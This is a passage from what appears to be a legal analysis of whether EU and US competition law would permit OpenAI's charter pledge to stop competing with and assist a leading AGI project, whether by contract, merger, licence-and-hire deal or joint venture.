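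The counterargument is that the Court of Justice interprets restrictions by object narrowly. The Commission needs either reliable experience that a type of agreement is harmful or specific features that show the harm, and it has no experience of contracts meant to prevent an AGI disaster. This is a fair argument about the contract's purpose, but it is weaker when applied to OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI would be leaving a market by agreement with a competitor. The Commission also notes that it can condemn an agreement even if it has never condemned a similar one.

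Of the three drafts discussed under American law, the payment for leaving would be a restriction by object. The exit with a technology licence probably would be too, because the exit is not necessary for the licence. The pooled-research draft would have a good chance of getting a full analysis of its effects if OpenAI stopped only frontier training, and only while the joint team was working.

### The Wouters exception

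EU courts sometimes allow restrictions that serve the public interest without requiring the companies to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar association had banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban restricted competition but held that it did not infringe the treaty because the association could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. Four years later the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport.

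This would be the ideal defence for the pledge, because a judge could weigh safety directly. Hua and Belfield mention it in a footnote, but warn that the Dutch rule differed in having a public-law character. OpenAI and the leader would be two companies making a private contract, with nobody responsible for the profession or the public.

The Court of Justice has since limited the exception. Twelve leading football clubs announced a European Super League in 2021, and FIFA and UEFA, the sport's world and European governing bodies, threatened to punish clubs and players that took part. Their rules required new competitions to get their approval but set no clear criteria for giving it. In the *Superleague* judgment of December 2023, the Court held that the *Wouters* exception does not cover restrictions by object, which companies can justify only under Article 101(3), if at all.

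OpenAI would therefore need to defeat the argument that the pledge restricts competition by object before it could rely on *Wouters*. Even then, it would have to show that the restriction was necessary for its aim and went no further than it had to. A rule that a professional body made for every AI engineer would fit the exception much better than a contract that removed one laboratory from the market.

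### The four conditions and the dilemma

In most cases the contract's fate would depend on Article 101(3), where the companies have to prove that they meet all four conditions.

The first condition is a real benefit, which here would be a safer and more thoroughly tested system. Hua and Belfield think the companies could show this most easily by combining different strengths, such as one company's testing methods and the other's model. It would be harder to show that AI became safer simply because fewer companies were racing. Competition authorities generally expect rivalry to improve products, so OpenAI would need evidence that this race makes them worse.

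The July 2026 statement by senior laboratory employees about competitive pressure supports the general claim, but the Commission wants concrete, verifiable benefits. OpenAI would have to estimate how much more testing the leader would do because OpenAI had left, and it cannot do that from employees' opinions about the industry.

Hua and Belfield suggest relying on ordinary cost savings as well, because they are easier to measure. This would probably not help much. According to the European Commission, the money a company saves by abandoning research is unlikely to benefit consumers unless products arrive sooner or the remaining research is more likely to succeed.

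The companies must also show that the restriction is indispensable. An authority would ask why outside audits or closer monitoring would not make AI just as safe, and why OpenAI could not stop competing on its own. The best answer is that a contract can give OpenAI access to the leader's unreleased systems and a promise that the leader will use the extra time for testing, neither of which OpenAI could get alone. The charter does not ask the leader for such a promise. Adding one would strengthen OpenAI's case, but it would need careful wording, because a leader that agreed to develop its technology more slowly would be accepting another restriction on competition.

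Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, which means they must be no worse off overall. "Consumers" here means the companies' customers, including businesses. If subscribers paid more or had fewer models to choose from, the gain in safety would have to make up for it.

The last condition, that enough competition must remain, leads to what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22. The more competitors are still racing, the more likely the contract is to be lawful, but the less it will slow the race.

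Suppose five laboratories are within three months of one another. If OpenAI stops competing and helps the leader, three others still compete with it, so the companies have a fair chance of meeting the last condition. But the leader is under almost as much pressure as before. Suppose instead that OpenAI and the leader are two years ahead of everyone else. OpenAI's exit would end the race for a time, but it would also remove the only company able to challenge the leader at the frontier.

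Hua and Belfield suggest enough cooperation to dampen the race, with enough competitors left to satisfy the law. They expect this to happen by itself to some extent, because some companies will not make the pledge. In principle, laboratories a year behind could still compete with the leader for customers of existing products, while the leader had some months to test its next system without being rushed. But the condition also covers competition in innovation. The companies would have to persuade an authority that the remaining competitors were close enough to keep the leader innovating, after arguing that OpenAI's exit had relieved the pressure on the leader.

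Later changes in the market would not necessarily make the companies' agreement unlawful. Some agreements cannot be undone, and the European Commission judges those on the facts at the time the companies carry them out. It gives the example of two companies that abandon separate research on a wholly new product and pool their efforts. If enough other companies had competing projects at that time, the decision to abandon separate research remains lawful even if all the other projects later fail. The Commission could still object to arrangements that the companies can change, such as a plan to sell the product together.

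Hua and Belfield also advise moving a laboratory into a related field, such as AI safety, instead of closing it. Customers would lose OpenAI's next models either way, so this would reduce the harm only if OpenAI were free to return to the market.

### Whether the sustainability rules help

The guidelines contain a new chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. It was written mainly with pollution and animal welfare in mind, but its definition of sustainability is broad enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. The definition is based on the idea that people today should not harm the prospects of future generations. The chapter does not mention AI safety, but preventing a catastrophe would fit the definition reasonably well.

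A safety aim would not be a defence in itself, since the European Commission says companies cannot escape the prohibition just by referring to a sustainability objective. The Commission's chapter on sustainability agreements offers favourable treatment for shared standards, but not for agreements that limit the companies' output. Laboratories could perhaps use it for a common testing standard that was open to everyone and did not raise prices significantly, but OpenAI could not use it for a promise to leave the market.

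The chapter is more useful on who benefits. An American judge might ignore protection that subscribers receive as members of the public, but the Commission accepts some benefits to society if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe the cleaner air. People who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton may live far from the fields where farmers use less water, so that benefit does not count in the same way. Preventing a worldwide AGI disaster would protect every subscriber, so the overlap is about as complete as it can be.

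Only the benefit that reaches customers counts, but even that could be large. Suppose OpenAI's exit raised the price of a subscription by €60 a year but reduced the chance of a disaster that year by one in a thousand. If such a disaster would cost each subscriber the equivalent of €100,000, the expected benefit would be €100 per subscriber, which is more than the price increase. If the exit reduced the chance by only one in two thousand, the benefit would be €50, and customers would be worse off.

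Nobody can estimate the probability with that much precision, and an authority would be right to distrust a company that claimed to. The companies could also survey customers on whether they would pay more for AI that was less dangerous to others, because the Commission accepts that kind of evidence. But customers who would pay more for a safer model would not necessarily pay more to have one fewer company selling it.

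### Fines and the single continuous infringement

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 101. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly reached a rate of roughly $50 billion a year in late 2026, which would make its maximum fine about $5 billion. The Commission could fine the leader separately, based on the leader's turnover. If the leader were Google, the maximum would be more than $35 billion, because the limit would be based on the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which exceeded $350 billion in 2024.

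The fine could depend heavily on whether the Commission treated the pledge and its execution as one offence, which EU law calls a single and continuous infringement. According to Hua and Belfield, the Commission must show that the companies had an overall plan with a common objective and that each meant to contribute to it. It must also show that each company knew what the others were doing, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

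Suppose three laboratories privately agreed in 2027 to publish matching pledges, and in 2031 one of them stopped competing and began to help another. The Commission could treat the agreement and the later contract as one infringement lasting more than four years. The third laboratory might then be liable for a contract it had not signed, if it could have foreseen that contract when it joined the plan. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but that period would begin only when the whole infringement ended, so the companies could not argue that the 2027 agreement was too old to punish.

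The fine also rises with the length of the infringement. The Commission usually starts with a percentage of the company's European sales of the products concerned, multiplies it by the number of years, and adds a further percentage of one year's sales for a serious cartel. If OpenAI had $8 billion of such sales and the Commission set both percentages at 15, the fine would be $2.4 billion for a one-year infringement. For four years it would be $6 billion, which the Commission would have to reduce to the $5 billion maximum.

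A finding of a single infringement can occasionally help a company, because it receives one fine where it might have had two, each with its own 10 per cent limit. Hua and Belfield think such a finding usually hurts the company overall, since the fine tends to be higher and customers can claim damages for a longer period.

A rich laboratory might accept a $5 billion fine to avoid a catastrophe, but Hua and Belfield point out that the Commission can also order the companies to end the agreement and fine them up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they refuse. For OpenAI, at a turnover of $50 billion a year, that would be almost $7 million a day.

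The more serious problem for the pledge is that Article 101 makes the contracts it prohibits void. OpenAI could not reassure the leader by signing a promise not to return, because the leader could not enforce it. The leader would have to rely on OpenAI's word, just as it would if OpenAI had stopped on its own.

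## Carrying out the pledge through a merger, purchase or licence-and-hire deal

If the leader bought OpenAI, it would not have to trust OpenAI to keep its pledge, because no separate company would be left to resume competing. Hua and Belfield name a merger as one way to carry out the pledge, but their paper does not cover merger approval. The leader could buy the whole company, or only its models, chips and laboratories, leaving OpenAI as a shell. It could also license the technology and hire the staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with a smaller laboratory in 2024.

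### Why one company cannot conspire with itself

In 1972 Copperweld bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and ran it as a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal executive set up a competitor called Independence Tube, Copperweld warned Independence's equipment supplier that it might take legal action, and the supplier pulled out. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) because the two had "a complete unity of interest".

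After a merger, the leader could therefore close OpenAI's training programme and move its researchers to safety testing, just as it could close one of its own departments. Section 1 would not apply to those decisions. The merger agreement would still be a contract between competitors, but judges usually assess mergers under section 7 of the Clayton Act. Section 7 has no per se rule, so the companies can always answer the government's case with evidence.

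Antitrust law gives competitors a fuller hearing for merging than for agreeing to stop competing, even though a merger removes the competition more completely. The usual explanation is that merging companies combine their staff and equipment and may make something better or cheaper, while companies that only agree to leave each other alone gain only from the lack of competition.

EU law makes a similar distinction. The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 covers lasting changes in who controls a company, and Article 101 does not apply to the merger itself. Before a deal closes, the European Commission assesses whether it would "significantly impede effective competition". American clearance is less final. In 2020 the FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency had allowed in 2012 and 2014, but it lost the case in 2025.

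### How the review would proceed

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of large acquisitions and then wait, usually for 30 days. If either agency has concerns about a deal, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies cannot close until 30 days after both have complied. Companies reported 2,555 transactions in the year to September 2026, according to preliminary figures in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). Only a small share end in court. For example, the FTC and state attorneys general sued on 2 December to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after both companies had certified that they had complied with their second requests.

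The FTC introduced a longer merger filing form in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas overturned it a year later. The agencies have gone back to the old form while the FTC appeals. Debevoise's *Federal Court Overturns New HSR Rules* (2026) notes that California will have its own merger filing requirement from January 2027. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would probably have to comply.

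An agency that wanted to stop the deal would have to persuade a federal judge. The FTC used to ask a judge for a temporary block and then hold the full trial in-house, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. WilmerHale predicted in *The FTC’s Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) that such a change would lengthen the time to trial and, in practice, hold the FTC to the same standard as the Justice Department.

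Under the main EU test, companies must notify the Commission of a deal if their combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. The Commission then has 25 working days for an initial review and usually 90 more for any in-depth investigation. If the leader were a university spin-off with no sales, the deal would fall below the threshold. The Commission used to review some small deals at the request of member states that had no power to review them themselves. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests, in a case about Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company.

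### Which market, and how concentrated

The agencies define a market by imagining that one company controls all the products in it and asking whether that company could profitably raise prices, typically by 5 per cent. If the price of every frontier AI subscription rose from $20 to $21 and nearly all the subscribers stayed, frontier models would be a market of their own. If many subscribers switched to free models they could run themselves, the market would have to include those too.

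An agency could also define a market for developing AGI, even though nobody sells AGI. When the FTC challenged the Illumina deal, it alleged a market for tests that detect many cancers from one blood sample. A federal appeals court accepted that market in 2023, although most of the tests were still in development.

The agencies would then measure concentration under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued under President Biden. After the change of administration, the FTC's chairman told staff in a memo, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), that the guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still shaping the agencies' reviews. Under the guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every company's squared market share, by more than 100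 points to more than 1,800. They also do so if the merged company would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points.

The following shares are invented. Five laboratories make up the whole market, the largest is the leader, and OpenAI is the second largest.

| Laboratory | Share (%) | Share squared | After the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 30 | 900 | 3,025 (55 squared) |
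| OpenAI | 25 | 625 | part of the leader |
| Laboratory C | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Laboratory D | 15 | 225 | 225 |
| Laboratory E | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| **HHI** | | **2,250** | **3,750** |

The merger would give the leader 55 per cent of the market and raise the HHI by 1,500, fifteen times the threshold. The rise is twice the product of the two firms' shares (2 × 30 × 25). In a market this concentrated, a merger between OpenAI and a leader with a 30 per cent share would avoid the presumption only if OpenAI's share were below about 1.7 per cent.

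These results would not depend on which guidelines applied. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) calls the 2023 text a major departure from the 2010 guidelines, but this merger would also easily exceed the 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200. The presumption comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Philadelphia National Bank*, which concerned two banks that together would have held at least 30 per cent of their local market. Courts have cited the new guidelines for this presumption, as Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) shows.

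The companies' best chance would be to dispute the market definition. If the five laboratories supplied only half of a wider market and hundreds of tiny firms supplied the rest, every share in the table would halve. The merger would then raise the HHI from about 560 to about 940, and no presumption would apply. The FTC's case against Henkel, the owner of Loctite glue, shows how much the definition can matter. Henkel wanted to buy the competing brand Liquid Nails, and the FTC alleged a market limited to construction adhesives sold through retailers. JD Supra's *FTC Alleges Consumers Stuck on Loctite and Liquid Nails Brands* infers that the deal would not have triggered the presumption in a market for all construction adhesives.

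A deal with a leader that has no sales would not raise the HHI, but it could still be challenged. The 2023 guidelines also cover purchases that remove a company likely to enter the market. The leader could fit that description, because the charter's trigger requires OpenAI to believe that the leader will probably build AGI within two years.

### Whether OpenAI's share overstates its strength

The companies could rebut the presumption by showing that their market shares misrepresent the merger's likely effect on competition. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on past coal production to challenge a merger between coal producers. The Supreme Court let the merger stand because one of the companies had sold or used up most of its reserves, so it could not have competed hard for new contracts.

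OpenAI could argue that its 25 per cent share came from older models and that its research had fallen too far behind to keep it. This fits the pledge, which applies only when another project is ahead. But a laboratory, unlike a mine that has run out of coal, can catch up by raising money and hiring researchers. American judges also dislike the argument that a company is weak but not bankrupt. In *ProMedica v. FTC* (2014), a hospital merger case, an appeals court called it the "Hail-Mary pass of presumptively doomed mergers", referring to a desperate last throw in American football.

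The companies could also point out that positions in AI change within months, so last year's market shares may be a poor guide to next year's. That argument is stronger, but a judge would want to know who would take OpenAI's place. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and a merger would not make it cheaper for them.

### Efficiencies and safety gains

Merging companies often say they will make a better product together. A US court will count this benefit only if it is verifiable, reaches customers and cannot be achieved without the merger. Few judges, if any, have allowed a presumptively illegal merger on this ground alone.

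*FTC v. Heinz* (2001) is a useful comparison. Heinz and Beech-Nut, the second and third largest American makers of baby food, wanted to merge to compete better against Gerber, which had 65 per cent of the market. Heinz had an efficient factory and Beech-Nut had better recipes. The appeals court blocked the deal. It asked, among other things, whether Heinz could have improved its recipes by spending some of the purchase money on product development.

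A judge could ask the leader the same question about safety. If it wanted OpenAI's methods for detecting deception, it could license them, read the published papers or hire some of the people who developed them. The companies' strongest argument would be a benefit that required combining the two organisations, such as testing the leader's secret systems with several thousand of OpenAI's chips and researchers who know how OpenAI's models fail. But a joint project might achieve that too.

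The charter's argument that AGI is safer with fewer companies racing would be a weaker defence, because any gain in caution would come from the loss of competition that section 7 exists to prevent. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the Supreme Court said that a merger which may substantially lessen competition is not saved because "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" it may be beneficial. This rules out a safety defence in merger cases, much as *Professional Engineers* does in cases about agreements.

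The EU may become more receptive to such a deal. According to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), the Commission's draft merger guidelines of 30 April 2026 are its most far-reaching proposed overhaul of merger control in more than twenty years. Lawyers at Slaughter and May, summarised in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, think the draft makes efficiencies central to the assessment and shifts attention towards innovation and investment. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the Commission planned to explain how environmental resilience could help a deal and to finish the guidelines by the end of the year.

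OpenAI could build on this by arguing that protection from an AI disaster is a kind of resilience. But the Commission would still expect customers to benefit, and it has traditionally been sceptical of efficiency claims when a merger comes close to creating a monopoly. In the invented market, the merged company would have more than half of all sales, and the Commission often treats a share that large as evidence of dominance on its own.

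### The failing-firm defence and the promise to leave anyway

A merger can be lawful if one of the companies is about to collapse, because the market would lose it as a competitor anyway. The company must be unable to pay its debts in the near future or to recover through a bankruptcy reorganisation. It must also have looked in good faith for another buyer whose purchase would harm competition less.

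The Supreme Court applied the failing-firm defence strictly in *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969). One of the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, was losing money when it combined its business operations with the other. The Court rejected the defence because the owners were not about to close the paper and had not tried to sell it to anyone else. The FTC has recently been equally strict. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026) reports that the agency set demanding standards for the finances and the search for buyers when Fairfield Medical Center was for sale, and that the centre ended up with a buyer that raised fewer concerns.

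OpenAI could hardly use the failing-firm defence, because a company that loses money while investors keep funding it is not failing. It would also have trouble meeting the requirement to search for other buyers. OpenAI would want to sell only to a project it considered safety-conscious, but the defence would require it to seriously consider an offer from any buyer that would keep competing with the leader, including one that was careless about safety.

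The pledge could support an unusual version of the defence. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with the leader whether or not the two companies merge. Customers would therefore lose OpenAI as a competing supplier anyway, and the merger would affect only who got its staff and technology. The logic is sound, but an agency would reply that OpenAI is free to drop the pledge, and that another laboratory could buy its assets and use them to compete.

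The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had stopped on its own a year or so earlier and its researchers were leaving. The agencies would then look closely at whether it had decided alone. The leader would also be buying less, because model weights lose most of their value once competitors have trained better ones.

### Remedies that would restart the race

If the agencies objected, the companies could offer to change the deal. The usual remedy is to sell one of the overlapping businesses. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that such sales fell out of favour under Biden but the US agencies now accept them again, though they have mostly dismissed promises about future conduct as ineffective. McDermott Will & Schulte's *US M&A activity* (2026) advises companies to propose remedies early.

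In the invented market, the leader could sell OpenAI's 25 per cent to a newcomer, which would return the HHI to 2,250. That would satisfy the agencies but defeat the pledge, because the newcomer would race against the leader in OpenAI's place. The European Commission required a similar sale when two chemical companies, Dow and DuPont, merged in 2017. It feared that the merged company would do less research on new pesticides, so it made DuPont sell most of its worldwide pesticide research organisation. If it had the same fear about AI, it would want OpenAI's research laboratory to survive under another owner.

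A promise about conduct would suit the pledge better. The leader could agree to hold down the prices of existing models for several years, or to keep supplying businesses that had built products on them. McDermott Will & Schulte sees American authorities as newly willing again to accept such terms, citing the recent settlement over Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery. These promises would protect current subscribers but would not make up for the loss of the models that OpenAI would otherwise have made.

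### A promise not to compete as part of a sale

If the leader bought only OpenAI's assets, it would probably want OpenAI to promise not to start competing again. Courts have accepted such promises for centuries. In the English case *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), a baker transferred the lease of his bakehouse for five years and promised not to bake in the same parish during that time. He broke the promise, and the court held him to it. A buyer of a business is paying partly for its customers, and will pay much less if the seller can open nearby and win them back.

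The ancillary restraint test is simplest to apply to a sale of the business, because the sale is plainly a real transaction. The seller's promise not to compete must still match what the buyer bought. In 2022 the FTC objected to a deal in which the seller of about 60 petrol stations also agreed not to compete near some 190 others that the buyer already owned. If the leader bought only OpenAI's safety team and testing software, that purchase could not justify a promise by OpenAI to leave frontier research altogether.

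Under the Commission's rules, approval of a merger also covers a promise by the seller not to compete for up to three years, if the sale includes both customer goodwill and technical know-how. That might be enough for the pledge, since the leading project would expect to succeed within two years.

California generally voids agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, but it makes an exception for owners who sell their business. Researchers who sold OpenAI shares in the deal might therefore be able to make a valid promise not to compete, while those who owned none could join another laboratory immediately.

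### Why OpenAI could not stop before the deal closed

Copperweld would protect the two companies only after the merger. Until then they would be independent competitors, and the HSR Act would forbid the leader to take control of OpenAI during the waiting period, a violation known as gun-jumping. The pledge creates a risk of gun-jumping because OpenAI would naturally start by halting its training runs as soon as the companies had signed.

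A recent case involved almost the same conduct in another industry. XCL and Verdun, two American oil companies, agreed in 2021 to buy a competitor called EP Energy. The Department of Justice alleged that XCL immediately stopped EP from drilling new wells, from about 26 July to 16 August, and let it resume only after the buyers realised that the FTC would investigate. According to the FTC, the companies also coordinated on EP's customer contracts and prices, and EP ran short of crude oil when American supplies were already tight. In January 2025 the companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, which the Department of Justice called a record penalty for illegal coordination before a merger.

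In an older case, Flakeboard agreed in 2014 to buy several mills from SierraPine, a competing maker of particleboard. Before the waiting period ended, SierraPine closed one of the mills at Flakeboard's request, and the two companies steered its customers to Flakeboard. They later abandoned the deal because the Justice Department had concerns, but the mill stayed closed. They paid $3.8 million in penalties, and Flakeboard gave up $1.15 million in profits. The Department sued under section 1 as well as the HSR Act, and OpenAI and the leader would face the same two claims if OpenAI halted its work before the waiting period ended.

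The HSR penalties alone would not deter a company of OpenAI's size, since a year-long halt would cost it about $19 million at the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day. The larger risks are that customers would sue for three times their losses, and that the agencies would treat the halt as evidence that the merger's purpose was to end competition. In the EU, the maximum fine is the same as for a breach of Article 101. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for intervening in the business of PT Portugal, which it was buying, before the purchase was approved.

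Much larger American penalties concern the merger filing itself. In August 2026 the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million, subject to court approval. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) says the government had accused KKR of altering and omitting documents and of failing to file for two transactions. The government's complaint did not concern control of a company before closing.

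OpenAI and the leader could plan their merger during the antitrust review, and a clean team could study confidential data. But merger contracts usually require the seller to carry on its business as normal until closing, while the pledge calls for OpenAI to stop competing. A contested review often takes about a year. If the leader had a 30 per cent chance of building AGI in each of the next two years, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that it finished before the companies could lawfully stop competing.

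### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the American start-up behind the chatbot Pi, shows a way to avoid the wait. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, along with most of its staff. It also paid Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection continued to exist under its original shareholders and turned to selling AI to businesses.

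Regulators did not agree on what to call this, but none of them stopped it:

- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring the team together with the licence amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.
- Germany's Federal Cartel Office also thought that it was a merger, but found in November 2024 that Inflection did too little business in the country for German law to apply.
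- The European Commission had been preparing to review the deal at the request of seven member states. They withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment, so the Commission took no decision.
- The FTC opened an investigation. It also investigated Amazon's similar deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI, but by May 2026 it had not brought an enforcement action over any of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026).

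Much of the appeal of a licence-and-hire deal comes from the American filing rules. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and neither does hiring people. The leader could offer jobs to OpenAI's researchers, take a non-exclusive licence to its model weights, and begin work at once.

The FTC and the Justice Department report an increase in unreported deals that remove a competitor in practice. Their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), published in March, describes combinations of licences and hiring that leave the other company "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies say they are considering changes to the filing rules to cover these deals. The comment period closed on 26 May.

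Companies can also be penalised under the current rules. Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart devices, and Genesis MedTech agreed in July 2026 to pay $12 million to settle claims that they had structured a purchase to avoid a filing. Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) describes it as the largest penalty for failing to file. The case did not involve a licence-and-hire deal, but an email saying that OpenAI had chosen that structure to save time could be used as evidence that it was avoiding a filing.

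The deal could still be unlawful even if the companies did not have to report it, because Section 7 also covers acquisitions of assets that need no filing, and the agencies can sue after a deal closes. The reasons for clearing the Inflection deal would not apply to OpenAI, which is one of the largest laboratories in the world and has customers in Britain and Germany.

After a licence-and-hire deal, OpenAI would still be a separate company, so it and the other project could conspire under section 1. If OpenAI promised to leave the field, the deal would look like an agreement to exit with a technology licence attached, which a court would probably condemn. The companies could omit the promise and let OpenAI exit because it had lost its staff, but a plaintiff would then argue that both sides understood OpenAI would stop. In most such cases the plaintiff would have to find evidence of that understanding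 in internal emails, but OpenAI has published its intention in the charter.

A licence-and-hire deal might be too expensive even if the law allowed it. A few hundred million dollars in fees could repay Inflection's investors, but OpenAI's would expect hundreds of billions. A leader that paid that much for a licence that did not need to be exclusive would also have difficulty explaining what else it was buying.

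### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within days, it approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a safety-minded competitor, about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), an agency report of 21 November, cited two people briefed on the matter who said he had declined both the job and the merger.

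Later testimony suggests that the idea went a little further. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board at the time, said Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". He said the talks had ended over "practical obstacles", which the Marketing AI Institute thinks were probably the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. Sutskever also said that Helen Toner, another director, had suggested the merger, but she publicly disputed his account. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a short summary of a news story and so a weaker source, reports that Toner testified that the directors had discussed the merger on a late-night call. She considered it one of several difficult options while OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign.

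Neither antitrust law nor the pledge seems to appear in these accounts. The closest they come to the charter is a remark The New York Times attributed to Toner that weekend, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The pledge would not have applied in any case, because nobody was claiming that Anthropic was about to build AGI, and OpenAI was generally thought to be ahead. The board was looking for a new chief executive and a way to hold the company together.

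If the talks had continued, a merger of that size would almost certainly have needed an HSR filing, so the companies could not have combined for at least a month, and OpenAI's board had only days. Amodei could have become OpenAI's chief executive immediately, but only by leaving Anthropic, because section 8 of the Clayton Act restricts one person from serving as an officer or director of two competing companies.

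Microsoft made the faster offer, which was to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so by hiring the staff it could have acquired most of what made OpenAI a competitor without buying the company, and probably without a merger filing. Altman returned to OpenAI five days after his dismissal, and the staff stayed.

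## Carrying out the pledge through a joint venture or research collaboration

OpenAI could also help the leader without selling itself, by forming a joint venture in which both companies put money, chips or staff into one project and otherwise stay separate. The venture could be a new company that they both own or a contract to do research together. Either would meet the ancillary restraint test's requirement of a real joint project. But a promise not to compete must also be reasonably necessary to the project, so OpenAI would have to explain why the joint work could not go ahead while it kept training its own models.

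### What each contribution would require OpenAI to stop

None of the things OpenAI might contribute clearly requires it to close its own laboratory, though joint testing comes closest.

If OpenAI lent 40 per cent of its chips to the venture, its own models would improve more slowly. That slowdown would result from the loan itself, so a court would have little to object to. But a clause that barred OpenAI from training on the remaining 60 per cent, or from buying replacements, would not help the venture. Felstead lists shared computing for safety work as a benefit mainly because it allows faster testing and supports smaller laboratories, and neither requires the lender to leave its other chips idle.

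If OpenAI lent researchers to the leader, the leader could reasonably keep them off OpenAI's next model for some time after they returned. If OpenAI lent 300 of its 3,000 researchers, for example, that limit would cover only those 300. Separate offices and restricted access to files would help stop them from passing the leader's secrets to their colleagues.

OpenAI could share safety methods without stopping any of its work. It would probably be a more useful partner if it continued, because researchers learn more about a method for detecting deception when they can try it on models from two laboratories.

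**Joint evaluation.** The leader would have more to lose from joint evaluation, since OpenAI's testers would learn what the leader's unreleased system could do. If they told OpenAI's managers, the managers could change OpenAI's research plans. To prevent this, the companies could have the testers report only to the leader and to a small safety committee with no say over OpenAI's models. If the leader still refused joint evaluation, OpenAI would have some evidence that it needed a wider halt. But competitors can study a model once it is on sale, so this argument would justify a halt of months, not years.

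OpenAI's investors would want a share of the proceeds, which would make the venture harder to defend. Suppose OpenAI makes $8 a month per subscriber, and the leader pays OpenAI $2 a month for each subscriber the leader has. When a subscriber switches to the leader, OpenAI loses $6 instead of $8, so it has less reason to compete even if it has promised nothing. Sharing the income from something the joint team invented would be normal, but a share of all the leader's subscriptions would look like the fee that HBJ took from BRG in *Palmer*. OpenAI could avoid the problem by charging a fixed market rate for its chips and staff.

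### When a venture counts as one company

In 1998 Texaco and Shell combined their refining and petrol sales in the western United States in a joint venture called Equilon, which sold both brands at a single price. Owners of Texaco and Shell service stations sued, and an appeals court held that this could be illegal price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006). The two companies no longer competed in that market but took part in it jointly through Equilon, so Equilon was only pricing its own products. The justices did not apply the ancillary restraint test, because a venture's prices for what it sells are part of its core business.

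*Dagher* would help OpenAI if OpenAI and the leader moved all their frontier research into one joint laboratory. The laboratory could then decide which models to train and when to pause for testing, much as Equilon set its prices. *Dagher* would not help if OpenAI closed its laboratory while the leader kept its own, because the closure would have nothing to do with running the venture.

The Supreme Court assumed that Equilon was lawful because the station owners had not challenged its creation, which the FTC and several state attorneys general had reviewed and allowed. OpenAI and the leader could not count on the same assumption. In *United States v. Penn-Olin* (1964), which concerned a joint chemical plant, the Court held that section 7 of the Clayton Act covers joint ventures as well as mergers. Under the 2000 collaboration guidelines, the agencies would treat a venture as a merger if it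 ended all competition between the partners in a market and would not expire within a limited time, generally ten years. A permanent joint laboratory would therefore face most of the objections to a merger between OpenAI and the leader. A three-year venture might formally avoid those objections, but if AGI were two years away, it would still end competition between the two until AGI was built.

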